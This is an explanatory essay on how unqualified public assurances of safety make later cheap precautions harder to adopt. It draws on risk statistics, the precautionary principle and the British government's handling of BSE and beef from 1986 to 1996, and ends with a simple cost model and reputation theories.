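# How early declarations that something is safe constrain later precautionary policy

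## What it means to declare something safe

Governments, regulators and companies often tell the public that a product or technology is safe, usually to prevent needless alarm. If new evidence later makes some cheap precaution sensible, taking it appears to contradict the earlier assurance, and officials may delay the precaution or drop it. The best-documented case is the British government's assurances about beef during the epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). This fatal brain disease of cattle turned out to cause a fatal human disease, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD). The same difficulty can arise with a vaccine, a chemical or an AI system.

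### Three kinds of statement

How far a safety statement limits later policy depends partly on its form. The AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 makes a convenient example, because published figures exist for its risks. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication put the risk of serious harm from its side effects at 11 per million for people aged 25 and 4 per million for people aged 55, in a comparison that *‘Erring on the side of rare events’?* reproduces. An official with those figures could say any of the following:

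- "The vaccine is safe." This is a categorical safety declaration, with no degree, condition or expiry attached.
- "The vaccine seriously harms about 11 in a million people aged 25 and about 4 in a million aged 55." This is a graded statement, which gives a level or range of risk.
- "The vaccine is safe for people over 40, as long as monitoring finds no rise in serious side effects." This is a conditional safety claim, which holds only while the named conditions do.

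Suppose the estimate for 25-year-olds doubles. An official who gave figures can publish new ones, and an official who named conditions can announce that one has failed. An official who said only "The vaccine is safe" has no figure to update or condition to check, and must either stand by the statement or retract it. The same comparison put the risk of dying of COVID-19 at 23 per million at age 25 and 800 per million at age 55, which makes the case for this vaccine much stronger for older people. An official who had published both sets of figures could later offer younger people a different vaccine without retracting anything. A precautionary revision is a change like this, in which policy tightens because the risk now looks larger or less certain than officials had said.

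### What "safe" means to speakers and listeners

Specialists rarely use "safe" to mean that no harm can occur. The International Civil Aviation Organization defines safety as the state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level" (quoted by the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen). Similarly, according to *Public perspective on potential treatment intervention harm in clinical trials* (Phillips, Bi and colleagues, 2024), drug regulators consider a drug safe enough for its intended use if its harms do not outweigh its potential benefits.

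Both definitions combine a factual estimate of how likely and how bad the harm is with a value judgement about how much of it people should accept. Science can inform the value judgement but cannot settle it. Two experts may agree that a vaccine seriously harms 11 people in a million and still disagree about whether it is safe. The judgement can also change when the facts about the vaccine have not, for example because a better one has become available. *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) describes two ways of fixing the acceptable level. Authorities can infer it from the risks that people seem to put up with, or they can set it in advance, as they do in aviation, rail and medicine.

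The quality of the knowledge matters too. Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that safety cannot simply be the inverse of risk, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate and some estimates rest on much less evidence than others. If two chemicals each had an estimated risk of one in a million, but one estimate came from fifty years of close study and the other from a single computer simulation, few people would call them equally safe. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a review of how authorities responded to early warnings about hazards, similarly separates three states of knowledge. Under "risk", experts know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under "uncertainty", they know the outcomes but lack a basis for the probabilities, and under "ignorance", some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Chlorofluorocarbons were a case of ignorance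 for decades. They were inert and benign in ordinary conditions, and until 1974 no one had proposed a mechanism by which they could destroy stratospheric ozone.

A listener who hears only the word "safe" learns little of this. Peter Sandman, who writes on risk communication, warned in *Risk Words You Can't Use* (The Synergist, 2005) that the word lets people imagine they were promised zero risk, and that they will protest when the risk proves greater than zero. He advised replacing the question "Is it safe?" with "How safe is it?"

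There is some survey evidence that people do hear a promise of this kind. In a national survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, reported in CBS News' *Puzzling pills*, one in four believed that the Food and Drug Administration allows only drugs without serious side effects. For *Perception of Food Safety by Food Manufacturers and Food Safety Professionals*, in Food Safety Magazine, Omar Oyarzabal of the University of Vermont polled people who work in food safety and got 123 responses. Asked for the best definition of safety, 59% chose "free of harmful elements", close to the 62% who had chosen it in an earlier survey of the American public. That result is weaker than it looks because neither survey offered an answer like "risk below an acceptable level", and the public survey let people pick several answers.

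Other evidence, however, shows that listeners can think of safety as conditional or a matter of degree. Phillips and colleagues asked two small groups of the public, twelve people in all, what "safety" meant to them in connection with medicines. One group took it conditionally, as in "safe if taken as per instructions", and the other thought it covered what the prescribing guidelines say. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) found that people often use "safe" comparatively in everyday language ("safer than"), which they treat as evidence against reading it as an all-or-nothing word. But an unqualified "it is safe" specifies no degree, and a sizeable minority seem to take it to mean zero risk.

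### "No evidence of harm"

Officials who avoid the word "safe" often say instead that there is no evidence of harm. This sounds more careful and may be literally true, but many listeners will conclude that there is no harm. In *The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health*, Cummings (2015) treats this inference as an argument from ignorance, the reasoning that a claim is false because nobody knows it is true. Logicians long classed this as a fallacy, but Cummings argues that it is reasonable if the body of knowledge is complete enough for the harm to have shown up in it and someone has searched it exhaustively.

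Scrapie, a brain disease of sheep related to BSE, met both conditions. Brown and colleagues finished a 15-year study of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in France in 1987, reviewed the world literature, and found no sign that scrapie passes to humans. Cummings thinks they could reasonably conclude that it does not. The same claim about BSE had no such support, because the disease was new and illnesses of its kind can take decades to appear. The European Environment Agency adds that British officials kept citing the absence of evidence while nobody was looking for any, and calls this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

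The phrase "no evidence" can also mislead people into alarm. In April 2020 the World Health Organization said there was no evidence that people who had recovered from COVID-19 were protected from a second infection. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, point out that this could mean scientists had looked for immunity and failed to find it, or that they had not looked yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The phrase no evidence is a red flag* gives examples of the same phrase in headlines about airborne spread of COVID-19, which no study had yet shown in early 2020, and in headlines dismissing a claim that vaccines had killed 45,000 people.

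### The rule of three

Statisticians can calculate how much risk a clean record leaves possible. Suppose a product harms each user independently with the same small probability p. The chance that none of n users is harmed is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a reminder to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

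No feasible trial can show that the number of cases of an adverse event will be zero. If 3,000 people use a product in a trial and none suffers the event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If 50 million people then use the product, that bound allows up to 50,000 cases. A trial ten times as large with the same result would still allow 5,000. To bring the bound down to a single case, the trial would need 150 million people, three times as many as will ever use the product.

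*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. The investigators noted that even if none of the patients had a liver problem, the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group to see whether the drug produced more than the usual number.

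The rule can make a product look safer than it is, because it assumes that the people in the trial resemble later users and that the investigators would have noticed the harm. Following three thousand people for a year, for example, reveals almost nothing about a disease that takes ten years to develop. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises readers who see the claim "the drug was safe" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long.

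The bound can also make a product look more dangerous, if people mistake it for a best estimate. The true number of cases in the example might be 50,000, or 50, or none. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be candid than conservative, which means starting from a prior, a set of probabilities that reflects what people knew before the trial, and updating it with the result. The choice of prior matters a good deal. If every possible rate of harm seemed equally likely beforehand, a trial of 3,000 people that found no harm leaves an expected 16,700 cases among 50 million users. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, gives about 8,300. If experience with similar products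 suggested a rate near one in a million, the expected number is about 50, almost the same as before the trial.

### Treating a small probability as zero

An expected 50 cases among 50 million users is small enough that an official might round it down to zero. In probability theory, later evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds that a hypothesis is true should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. If someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a food causes a certain disease, a finding that is 100 times more probable if it does raises the chance to about 9%. A second, independent finding of the same strength raises it to about 91%. But if the starting probability is exactly zero, the product is zero however many findings follow. The statistician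 Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

Few officials who call something safe believe the risk is zero. An official may privately put the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 and say "safe" because that seems close enough. But officials have to defend policy with reasons they can give in public. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a food will kill 50,000 people, and a £10 million measure would prevent all of those deaths. On the official's private estimate, the measure saves an expected 50 lives at £200,000 each, which is fairly easy to justify. On the public premise that the food is safe, the measure saves nobody and isn't worth even £1. The official can still act, but only by finding another reason for the measure or admitting that the earlier statement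 went too far. The earlier statement constrains the official only to the extent that they would lose trust, standing or legal position by introducing a measure that conflicts with it. How much they lose in practice is an empirical matter.

### The policy range and the precautionary principle

A precautionary measure is a step that someone takes against a possible harm before anyone has proved the harm. Governments usually have many such steps to choose from. The available measures, from doing nothing to removing the hazard completely, make up the policy range, and it helps to picture them as a ladder. For a suspect food the rungs above "do nothing" might be:

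1. **Monitoring.** Inspectors test the food and doctors report any cases of the suspected illness, while sales continue as before.
2. **Information.** The government publishes advice or requires a label, and consumers decide for themselves.
3. **Partial restriction.** The law bans the most hazardous ingredient, or bars sales to the most vulnerable people.
4. **Full restriction.** Nobody may sell the food.
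5. **Removal.** The authorities destroy existing stocks and eliminate the source of the hazard.

Every measure short of complete removal leaves some residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the measure in force. Different measures also call for different amounts of evidence. The European Environment Agency lists several levels of proof that a government might require before it acts, including "scientifically based suspicion", "reasonable grounds for concern", the "balance of evidence" and "beyond reasonable doubt". A government might begin monitoring on suspicion alone but wait to destroy stocks until the balance of evidence pointed to harm. It would have reason to adopt stronger measures sooner where the damage would be hard to undo, as with chemicals that persist in the environment for decades.

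The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to state when governments should act on incomplete evidence, but it has no agreed definition. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites academic work that counted at least 19. The weak form, adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious damage, which permits precaution without requiring it. The strong form, which the OECD illustrates with the Wingspread Statement of 1998, imposes a duty to act despite the uncertainty. It often reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to sell a product must supply evidence that it is safe. Critics object that the principle is vague and can stifle innovation. Precise versions have other problems. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines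 a rule that rejects whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe and rejects neither if the likelihoods are equal. If two options are equally likely to end in catastrophe but one is more likely to cause some lesser harm, the rule still accepts both. This contradicts the ordinary principle that, other things being equal, an option is better if it makes a bad outcome less likely.

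The European Commission's Communication of 2000 is more useful in practice than either form because it covers the full range of responses to an uncertain hazard. As the OECD summarises it, the right response may be a binding law, a recommendation, a research project or nothing at all. Any measure should be proportionate, should not aim at zero risk and should remain open to review as the science develops. The Communication sets three prerequisites for invoking the precautionary principle: scientific uncertainty, an identified possible harm and a scientific evaluation. A government that has declared a product safe without qualification has in effect told the public that there is no uncertainty and no harm to identify. It would have to withdraw at least part of that declaration before it could explain why the principle applied.

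## The case of British beef, 1986 to 1996

In November 1986 the Central Veterinary Laboratory, part of Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF), identified the first cases of BSE. For most of the next ten years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Most of what outsiders know about the decisions in between comes from the BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, which took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and published many internal papers. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, by the policy researchers van Zwanenberg and Millstone, uses those papers to argue that the government's assurances made it harder to take precautions. Their account is selective, as they acknowledge, but it quotes minutes and memos in which officials gave their reasons at the time.

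### The choices open in 1987 and 1988

The brains of the sick cattle looked much like those of sheep with scrapie, and MAFF's scientists suspected that cattle had caught the disease from feed containing the rendered remains of sheep. Contaminated feed soon proved to be the main route of infection, but the original source of the disease remained unclear. The scrapie theory was reassuring because scrapie was not known to infect people. But even if BSE did come from scrapie, it might still infect people, because experiments had shown that once a strain of scrapie has jumped to a new species, scientists cannot predict which other species it will infect. Nobody knew which parts of a cow carried the infection, and no test could reliably detect it in a live animal before symptoms appeared.

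Early in 1988 the Under Secretary in MAFF's Animal Health Group told colleagues there was no evidence that people could catch BSE, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

At this point the government had a wide range of policy options. To eradicate the disease, it would have had to slaughter every animal that might have eaten contaminated feed. Almost all dairy herds had eaten feed containing meat and bone meal, and most beef cattle were bred from dairy herds, so this would have meant killing nearly all the cattle in the country. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost at £12–15 billion. Compensation, at £865 for each of about 12 million cattle, comes to more than £10 billion of that, and the rest covers slaughter, incineration and the effects on employment.

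At the cheap end, the government could have stopped farmers selling visibly sick animals for food. Most of the roughly 1,200 animals recorded as having BSE in 1987 and the first half of 1988 ended up as human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensation would have cost no more than £1,000 an animal and about £1.5 million in total. (The recorded cases come to £1.2 million, but farmers did not yet have to report the disease, so there were almost certainly more.) Between these extremes, the government could have banned meat from any herd with a case of BSE, or banned every tissue that scientists suspected of carrying the infection.

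For the first 20 months MAFF did none of these things. The ministry was responsible both for protecting consumers and for promoting the farming and food industries, and any control on beef implied that beef might be dangerous. The Chief Veterinary Officer warned his minister that publicity "might lead to hysterical demands for immediate, draconian Government measures" and might lead other countries to refuse British cattle. Officials decided against requiring farmers to report BSE because, as one of them explained, making the disease notifiable "might imply to the general public we know something they don't". MAFF also shared little of what it knew, and most doctors, outside scientists and ministers in other departments did not hear of BSE until early 1988. Officials therefore already feared that a precaution would look like an admission, well before the best-known assurances about beef were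 given. That fear probably helped to produce the assurances.

In February 1988, as cases rose and journalists took an interest, senior officials changed their minds and recommended a £1.5 million scheme to slaughter sick cattle and compensate their owners. They argued in private that the government would otherwise take the blame if BSE turned out to infect people. The Agriculture Minister, John MacGregor, refused. According to his private secretary's minute, he could not see what savings would pay for the scheme, and he thought it would damage exports. He also objected that the government had been publicly rejecting the same argument from sugar beet growers, who said that compensation helps to stem the spread of a disease.

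### The first controls

MacGregor's officials told him that he would need the support of the government's Chief Medical Officer to keep sick cattle in the food supply. As a result, the Chief Medical Officer learned of BSE in March 1988, 17 months after MAFF did. He insisted on an expert committee, and Sir Richard Southwood became its chairman. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the committee told the government to take sick cattle out of the food supply and compensate the farmers.

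Controls followed quickly. The government made BSE notifiable on 21 June, banned the feeding of ruminant protein to cattle and other ruminants from 18 July, and began slaughter and compensation on 8 August, according to *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom*, Cleeland's case study for the International Risk Governance Council. The government had delayed the feed ban by five weeks so that feed companies could use up their stocks, and Cleeland writes that the delay allowed many thousands more animals to become infected.

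These measures left gaps, and officials knew about some of them. Farmers could still feed the suspect protein to pigs and poultry, which ate most of it, because a wider ban would have deprived the rendering industry of its main market. The Chief Veterinary Officer admitted privately that nobody knew whether pigs could catch the disease. For the next six years or so, feed meant for pigs and poultry contaminated feed meant for cattle, which greatly prolonged the epidemic.

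Southwood's committee also did not recommend keeping the brains and other risky organs of apparently healthy cattle out of human food, even though cattle carry the infection for years before they look ill. Southwood explained in 1996 that "we felt it was a no-goer", because MAFF already thought the committee's proposals "pretty revolutionary". The committee had allowed for what the ministry would accept, and the ministry could then present its advice as purely scientific. Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2001), in *Politics of expert advice*, argue that officials used the committee to give "spurious scientific legitimation" to decisions that ministers, the meat industry or the public might otherwise have rejected.

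MAFF did ban these organs in November 1989, nine months after the committee reported. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone attribute the ban to events in industry. One of the government's own expert advisers revealed in confidence that he had privately advised pet food makers to stop using the organs. The pet food and meat products industries then told MAFF that they would remove the organs from their products whatever the government did, and ministers did not want to be upstaged.

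The specified bovine offal ban covered the brain, the spinal cord and some other organs. MAFF had picked tissues that were easy to remove and worth little. It left out lymph nodes and peripheral nerves, which were probably highly infectious but impractical to remove, and liver, which was probably less infectious but sold well. It also exempted calves under six months old. Removing their spinal cords would have raised slaughterhouse costs. The exemption made sense only if cows could not pass BSE to their calves, and scientists already knew that ewes pass scrapie to their lambs. By one estimate, between the middle of 1988 and the end of 1989 people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

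By the end of 1989, the government's three main controls were the feed ban, the slaughter of sick cattle and the offal ban. All three were meant to reduce people's exposure to BSE, and MAFF's scientists had made sure senior policy-makers knew the controls would not eliminate it. The government therefore had grounds for a graded statement, for example that the risk was probably small and that the controls had made it smaller.

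### Private advice and public assurance in 1990

On 10 May 1990 vets confirmed that a domestic cat had died of a disease like BSE. Cats do not catch scrapie, so the case was a sign that BSE could infect species that scrapie could not. Five days later John Gummer, now Agriculture Minister, answered a question in Parliament about BSE (Hansard, 1990). He called the danger to people "a remote and theoretical risk", said that the government's measures "fully protect the public", and repeated that British beef was "perfectly safe to eat". He added that nothing linked the cat's illness to BSE.

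On 16 May the Chief Medical Officer also said that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could eat British beef safely (Hansard). The next day in the Commons, a Conservative MP accused the opposition of taking its guidance from "a bogus professor and a dead cat" (Hansard). Gummer also fed his daughter a burger in front of reporters that year, and he may well have believed what he was saying about beef. Farmers Weekly's *Gummer on menu at BSE Inquiry* (1998) reports that he later told the Inquiry he would not have called beef safe unless he had eaten it himself or fed it to his children.

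His scientific advisers were more careful. The government had just set up a permanent body, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), under David Tyrrell. In May 1990 SEAC told policy-makers that it "would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk". It also said that insisting on zero risk was inappropriate, so ministers could have admitted a small risk and argued that people should accept it.

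On 7 June Gummer assured MPs that science had clearly shown British beef to be "perfectly safe". In the same session, he listed the Tyrrell committee among the authorities that made the government "utterly sure" that confidence in beef was justified (Hansard). On 18 June the Welsh Secretary, David Hunt, went further and said there was "no risk to public health from eating British beef" (Hansard). SEAC had advised against almost exactly this statement a month earlier.

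The committee's written advice also changed on its way to ministers. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on the safety of beef for the Chief Medical Officer. SEAC noted in the draft that the offal ban did not cover some edible organs in which scientists had occasionally found low levels of infection. It also wrote, of those who wanted an absolute guarantee of safety, "No scientist is in a position to do that at ...". The draft then circulated in the Department of Health and MAFF for comments. When a MAFF official sent the later version to ministers, he told them that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone report that both passages were among the cuts. Ministers therefore knew that the paper had been softened, but the public had no way of knowing.

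Gummer's appearance on 7 June also shows how awkward a partial precaution had become. He had just returned from Brussels, where he had persuaded France, Germany and Italy to lift their bans on British beef. In return, Britain had agreed not to export beef on the bone from farms with recent cases of BSE. The opposition spokesman, David Clark, asked whether British shops could now sell beef that it would be illegal to sell in France. Gummer answered that British slaughterhouses removed the dangerous organs more reliably than foreign ones, and that British consumers were therefore already better protected.

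He then explained why he would not adopt measures that the scientists had not asked for: "Once one does that, one cannot stand anywhere". If the government accepted one unscientific demand, it would have no reason to refuse the next. He left some room for a precautionary revision by saying that he would act if new information led the scientists to recommend something more. But three weeks earlier he had described the offal ban as a precaution that "goes beyond the scientific advice", which means that the government should not have introduced it under the rule he laid down in June.

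### The precautions that MAFF refused

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone describe several cheap or simple precautions that MAFF turned down because of what they would have implied about the safety of beef. The earliest example, from before the offal ban took effect, concerns mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones after butchering. This meat was widely known to contain bits of nervous tissue, which could be highly infectious. According to the minutes of a MAFF meeting in September 1989, those present recognised the possible danger and remarked on the "illogicality" of what they were doing, and on how easily they might have to concede that materials outside the proposed ban were dangerous too. The minutes end with "It was agreed not to raise it".

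In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, warned that every method workers used to remove cattle brains contaminated the meat on the head. It proposed cutting off the head meat before splitting the skull, which changed only the order of the work. MAFF's ministers had "qualms" about the existing practice and thought they ought to ban it, but their officials talked them out of it. A senior official in the Meat Hygiene Division told the Minister for Food that new rules would "fuel debate on BSE generally" and lead to demands for action on spinal cords. The official wrote that a ban on splitting the spinal column would have "grave consequences for the industry" and for exports. After that, people would start to worry about nerve trunks and lymph nodes, which nobody can remove from a carcass.

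The official objected to the cost of the further measures that this one might lead people to demand, not to the cost of the measure itself.

MAFF also kept the Public Health Laboratory Service out of BSE policy throughout, although the Service was the country's established body for tracking new diseases. The Chief Medical Officer for Wales recalled that officials thought its involvement would be "tantamount to admitting the possibility of a human health risk". This is somewhat weaker evidence than the minutes and the memo because it is one person's recollection of other people's motives.

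MAFF was also slow to do research that could have contradicted its message. By examining the brains of a random sample of slaughtered cattle, it could have estimated how many infected animals people were eating. Clark called for this in the Commons on 7 June 1990. The laboratories had the capacity and the cost would have been fairly low, but by the time van Zwanenberg and Millstone were writing there had been only one such survey, in 1999, and it covered only cattle that could not legally enter the food supply. Another obvious experiment, feeding scrapie to cattle to see whether they developed BSE, would have tested the theory behind the government's early confidence, but it did not start until 1996. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think that senior policy-makers wanted to keep tight control over research. That is plausible, but for these two delays they cite no document as explicit as the minutes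 on recovered meat.

Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2007), in *Mad Cow Disease*, describe the government's position as "a narrative of total confidence and certainty" combined with an assumption of zero risk, which the government struggled to defend as contrary evidence built up. In their earlier account, they suggest that MAFF might have found these precautions easier to introduce if it had admitted that some risk existed and that eliminating it would be impractical or too expensive.

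The government sometimes revised its policy despite its assurances. In September 1990 scientists confirmed that they had infected a pig with BSE in the laboratory, and the next day the government extended the offal ban to all animal feed. Its advisers also sometimes supported leaving the rules unchanged. In March 1992 SEAC concluded that the existing measures adequately protected both people and animals. In Cleeland's chronology, though, new regulations always come after bad news.

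### Compliance with the offal ban

As evidence against the scrapie theory grew, the government came to rely on its controls to argue that beef was safe. Policy-makers occasionally conceded that BSE might not behave like scrapie, but they always maintained that the controls of November 1989 kept all potentially contaminated material out of food. By that argument, the safety of beef depended on slaughterhouse workers removing the right organs from every carcass.

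Yet MAFF also insisted that the offal ban was not scientifically necessary, since a necessary ban would have implied a real danger. Slaughterhouses therefore had to do extra work on every animal to comply with a rule that the ministry itself said the science did not require. A representative of enforcement staff said they were given the message that "there probably wasn't a problem anyway", and that the ban was perhaps "a bit of window dressing". The meat industry heard a similar message from its own side. According to Driver's *BSE* (2000), the Inquiry criticised a former head of the Meat and Livestock Commission for public statements in 1990 that exaggerated the safety of beef and suggested that the precautions had been unnecessary.

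In 1995, almost six years after the offal ban began, enforcement officers made unannounced visits to slaughterhouses and found 48% of them breaking the rules.

It is hard to tell how much the government's message contributed to this failure. The Inquiry also found that officials had not thought properly about the terms of the ban, and Cleeland describes the ban as all but unenforceable. Lord Phillips thought a political desire for deregulation had made enforcement worse. A well-drafted rule with regular inspections might have worked even if slaughterhouse workers doubted the need for it. Still, someone who spoke for the enforcers supports van Zwanenberg and Millstone's explanation, and it is easy to see why people would be careless about a rule the government says isn't really needed.

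Poor compliance also undermined the scientific advice. The Inquiry found that ministers' advisers did not always have full information about how well slaughterhouses were applying the controls. When SEAC judged a measure adequate, it may have been assessing the measure as written rather than as applied.

### The collapse of March 1996

The epidemic in cattle passed 100,000 cases in July 1993. In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in exceptionally young people, three of whom died of it that year. On 20 March 1996 SEAC announced that it had identified a new disease pattern, now called vCJD, and concluded that the most probable cause was food contaminated with BSE.

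The government had no contingency plan. Many of those responsible had hoped and believed that nobody would find a link between BSE and human illness. Within days the European Commission had banned exports of British beef, and the government soon barred cattle over 30 months old from the human food supply. By Cleeland's count, Britain eventually killed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution. The government had refused for years to change the order in which workers cut up a cow's head, but it ended up much closer to the most expensive option of 1987, and by then the public no longer believed it.

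A new Labour government announced the Inquiry in December 1997, and the 16-volume report came out in October 2000. The Inquiry judged the government's "campaign of reassurance" to have been a mistake. Nick Brown, then Agriculture Minister, set out its main conclusions in Hansard (2001). Ministers had gone beyond their officials' advice when they assured the public that beef was safe. They should have stressed the importance of the protective measures, but had instead given the impression that BSE posed no risk to people. The official line left no room for any other view, and scientists who disagreed with it were often derided. Lord Phillips said the object of the government's presentation "was sedation". When the link with vCJD emerged, people felt betrayed. Brown was criticising a government of the rival party, but he attributed each point to the report.

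The Inquiry was less critical of the controls themselves. It thought the government had chosen appropriate measures but had not always introduced them in time, designed them properly or enforced them. It also found that MAFF had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, a conclusion that van Zwanenberg and Millstone find hard to reconcile with the Inquiry's own evidence.

### The costs and the deaths

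In 1998, BSE was expected to cost Britain's agricultural departments £4.2 billion between 1996 and 2001, mostly to compensate farmers and other businesses. The export ban ended a trade worth £700 million a year. In the 12 months after March 1996, the value of the market for British beef fell by an estimated 36% in real terms, and the economy lost about £1.15 billion in value added.

Spending £1.5 million in 1987 would not have prevented all of this. People had eaten many infected cattle before anyone identified the disease, and eradicating it would have been hugely expensive even in November 1986. Stopping the sale of visibly sick animals would not have kept out infected animals that still looked healthy. The refused precautions would still have reduced exposure at low cost. Nobody could say in 2001 how much illness had come from eating the sick cattle of 1987 and 1988.

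For years nobody knew how many people would die. A 1999 estimate allowed for as few as 100 further cases of vCJD or as many as a million, because the disease takes years to appear and no one knew how many people were already carrying it. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), from the National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit (NCJDRSU), shows 56 deaths from vCJD by the end of 1999. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000 and had fallen to 2 a year by 2008. The unit's latest total is 178 definite or probable cases up to the end of 2023 (NCJDRSU, 2025). Because the disease is always fatal, that means about 120 more deaths than by the end of 1999, close to the bottom of the forecast range. Ministers in 1990 could not have known that the number would be so low.

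## Why small precautions become harder to take than none

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say MAFF refused cheap precautions because it had claimed that beef was entirely safe. They argue that once a government has made such a claim, a partial precaution is harder to defend than either doing nothing or trying to eradicate the hazard.

### The all-or-nothing argument

Their argument can be set out in four steps:

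1. The government says that there is no risk.
2. Any new measure, however cheap, then concedes that there is some risk, because nobody needs protection from a risk of zero.
3. Unless the measure removes the risk completely, people will ask why the government tolerates the rest.
4. Only two positions therefore look consistent. The government can hold the line, insisting that the existing controls give total protection, or it can try to eliminate the hazard.

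Eliminating BSE would have meant replacing almost the entire British herd. Maintaining the existing position was so much cheaper that officials preferred it even when they knew of useful measures they could take.

A government can consistently take one precaution without trying to eliminate the risk entirely. It can argue that removing the remaining risk would be too burdensome, as governments do when they defend speed limits under which some people still die. But that argument works only if the public accepts that some risk is tolerable, and a government that has said there is "no risk" has never asked people to accept that. It would have to raise the idea for the first time while admitting that its earlier statement was wrong, when people have the least reason to believe it.

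The argument claims that the first precaution, however small, damages the government's credibility. It also claims that the public will not accept a partial measure. Either claim could be true without the other, and they affect policy differently, as simple arithmetic makes clearer.

### A simple model

This model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from BSE or any other real case. Let x be the amount of precaution, from 0 (doing nothing) to 1 (removing the hazard completely). Let H be the expected harm if the government does nothing, and D the cost of complete removal. The government wants to minimise

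Dx + H(1 − x)² + K (with K counted only if x is above 0).

Because of the squared term, the early steps do the most good. Going halfway incurs half of D but prevents three-quarters of the harm. K is what the government loses by contradicting its earlier statement, and it is the same for a tiny precaution as for a drastic one.

Suppose first that D is 8 and the government has made no declaration, so K is 0. A small precaution becomes worth taking once H exceeds 4, and the best amount of precaution, x, is then 1 − 4/H, which grows smoothly from zero. At H = 10, the best x is 0.6. The precaution costs 4.8 and the remaining harm is 1.6, for a total of 6.4, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

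Now suppose the government has called the product safe and K is 5. The best precaution at H = 10 saves only 3.6, which is less than K, so the government does nothing. When H reaches about 11.6, it jumps to a precaution of about 0.66. If the public also demands zero residual risk, the only choices left are x = 0, which costs H, and x = 1, which costs 8 + 5 = 13. The government then waits until H exceeds 13 and removes the hazard completely.

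| Reversal cost K | Harm H at which action starts | Size of the first step | Harm H at which action starts if only 0 and 1 are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | close to 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 0.39 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 0.57 | 11 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 0.66 | 13 |

The reversal cost causes most of the delay. It also rules out small precautions, but not larger partial measures. Only the demand for zero risk rules out every partial measure. That demand also causes some delay, because the government must either pay for complete removal or do nothing, but it adds little delay once K is 5.

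Even a low reversal cost raises the level of harm at which the government acts. A K of 1, which is an eighth of the cost of complete removal, raises it from 4 to 6.6. The first small precaution brings only a small net gain, so a small fixed cost is enough to cancel it.

The demand for zero risk also makes the government eventually overreact. Leaving aside the reversal cost, at H = 14 it removes the hazard completely at a cost of 8, when a precaution of 0.71 would have brought the total down to 6.9. The same declaration therefore produces too little precaution for a long time and then too much. British policy on BSE followed roughly this pattern, although the government also knew far more about the danger in 1996 than in 1990.

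These results depend on K being fixed. If the reversal cost were 5x instead, so that a small precaution embarrassed the government only slightly, the effect would be the same as raising D from 8 to 13. Action would start at H = 6.5 and grow smoothly from zero. The BSE papers give some support for a fixed cost, because officials feared that even making the disease notifiable would alarm the public. The papers also suggest that K should include the cost of further controls that one concession might invite.

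### Why changing course damages a reputation

The model assumes, without explaining why, that a government is penalized for reversing its position. That assumption needs justifying, since a government that corrects a mistake is behaving better than one that hides it. Economists and political scientists have built several models in which changing course carries a penalty even when the audience is perfectly rational.

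*Why Do Policy Makers Stick to Inefficient Decisions?* (Dur, 2001) presents the model closest to the present problem. A politician introduces a policy and then learns whether it works. Voters do not learn this, but they see whether the politician keeps or repeals the policy. Because competent politicians design successful policies more often, voters infer from a repeal that the policy failed and that the politician is less likely to be competent. They then vote for whichever candidate seems more competent.

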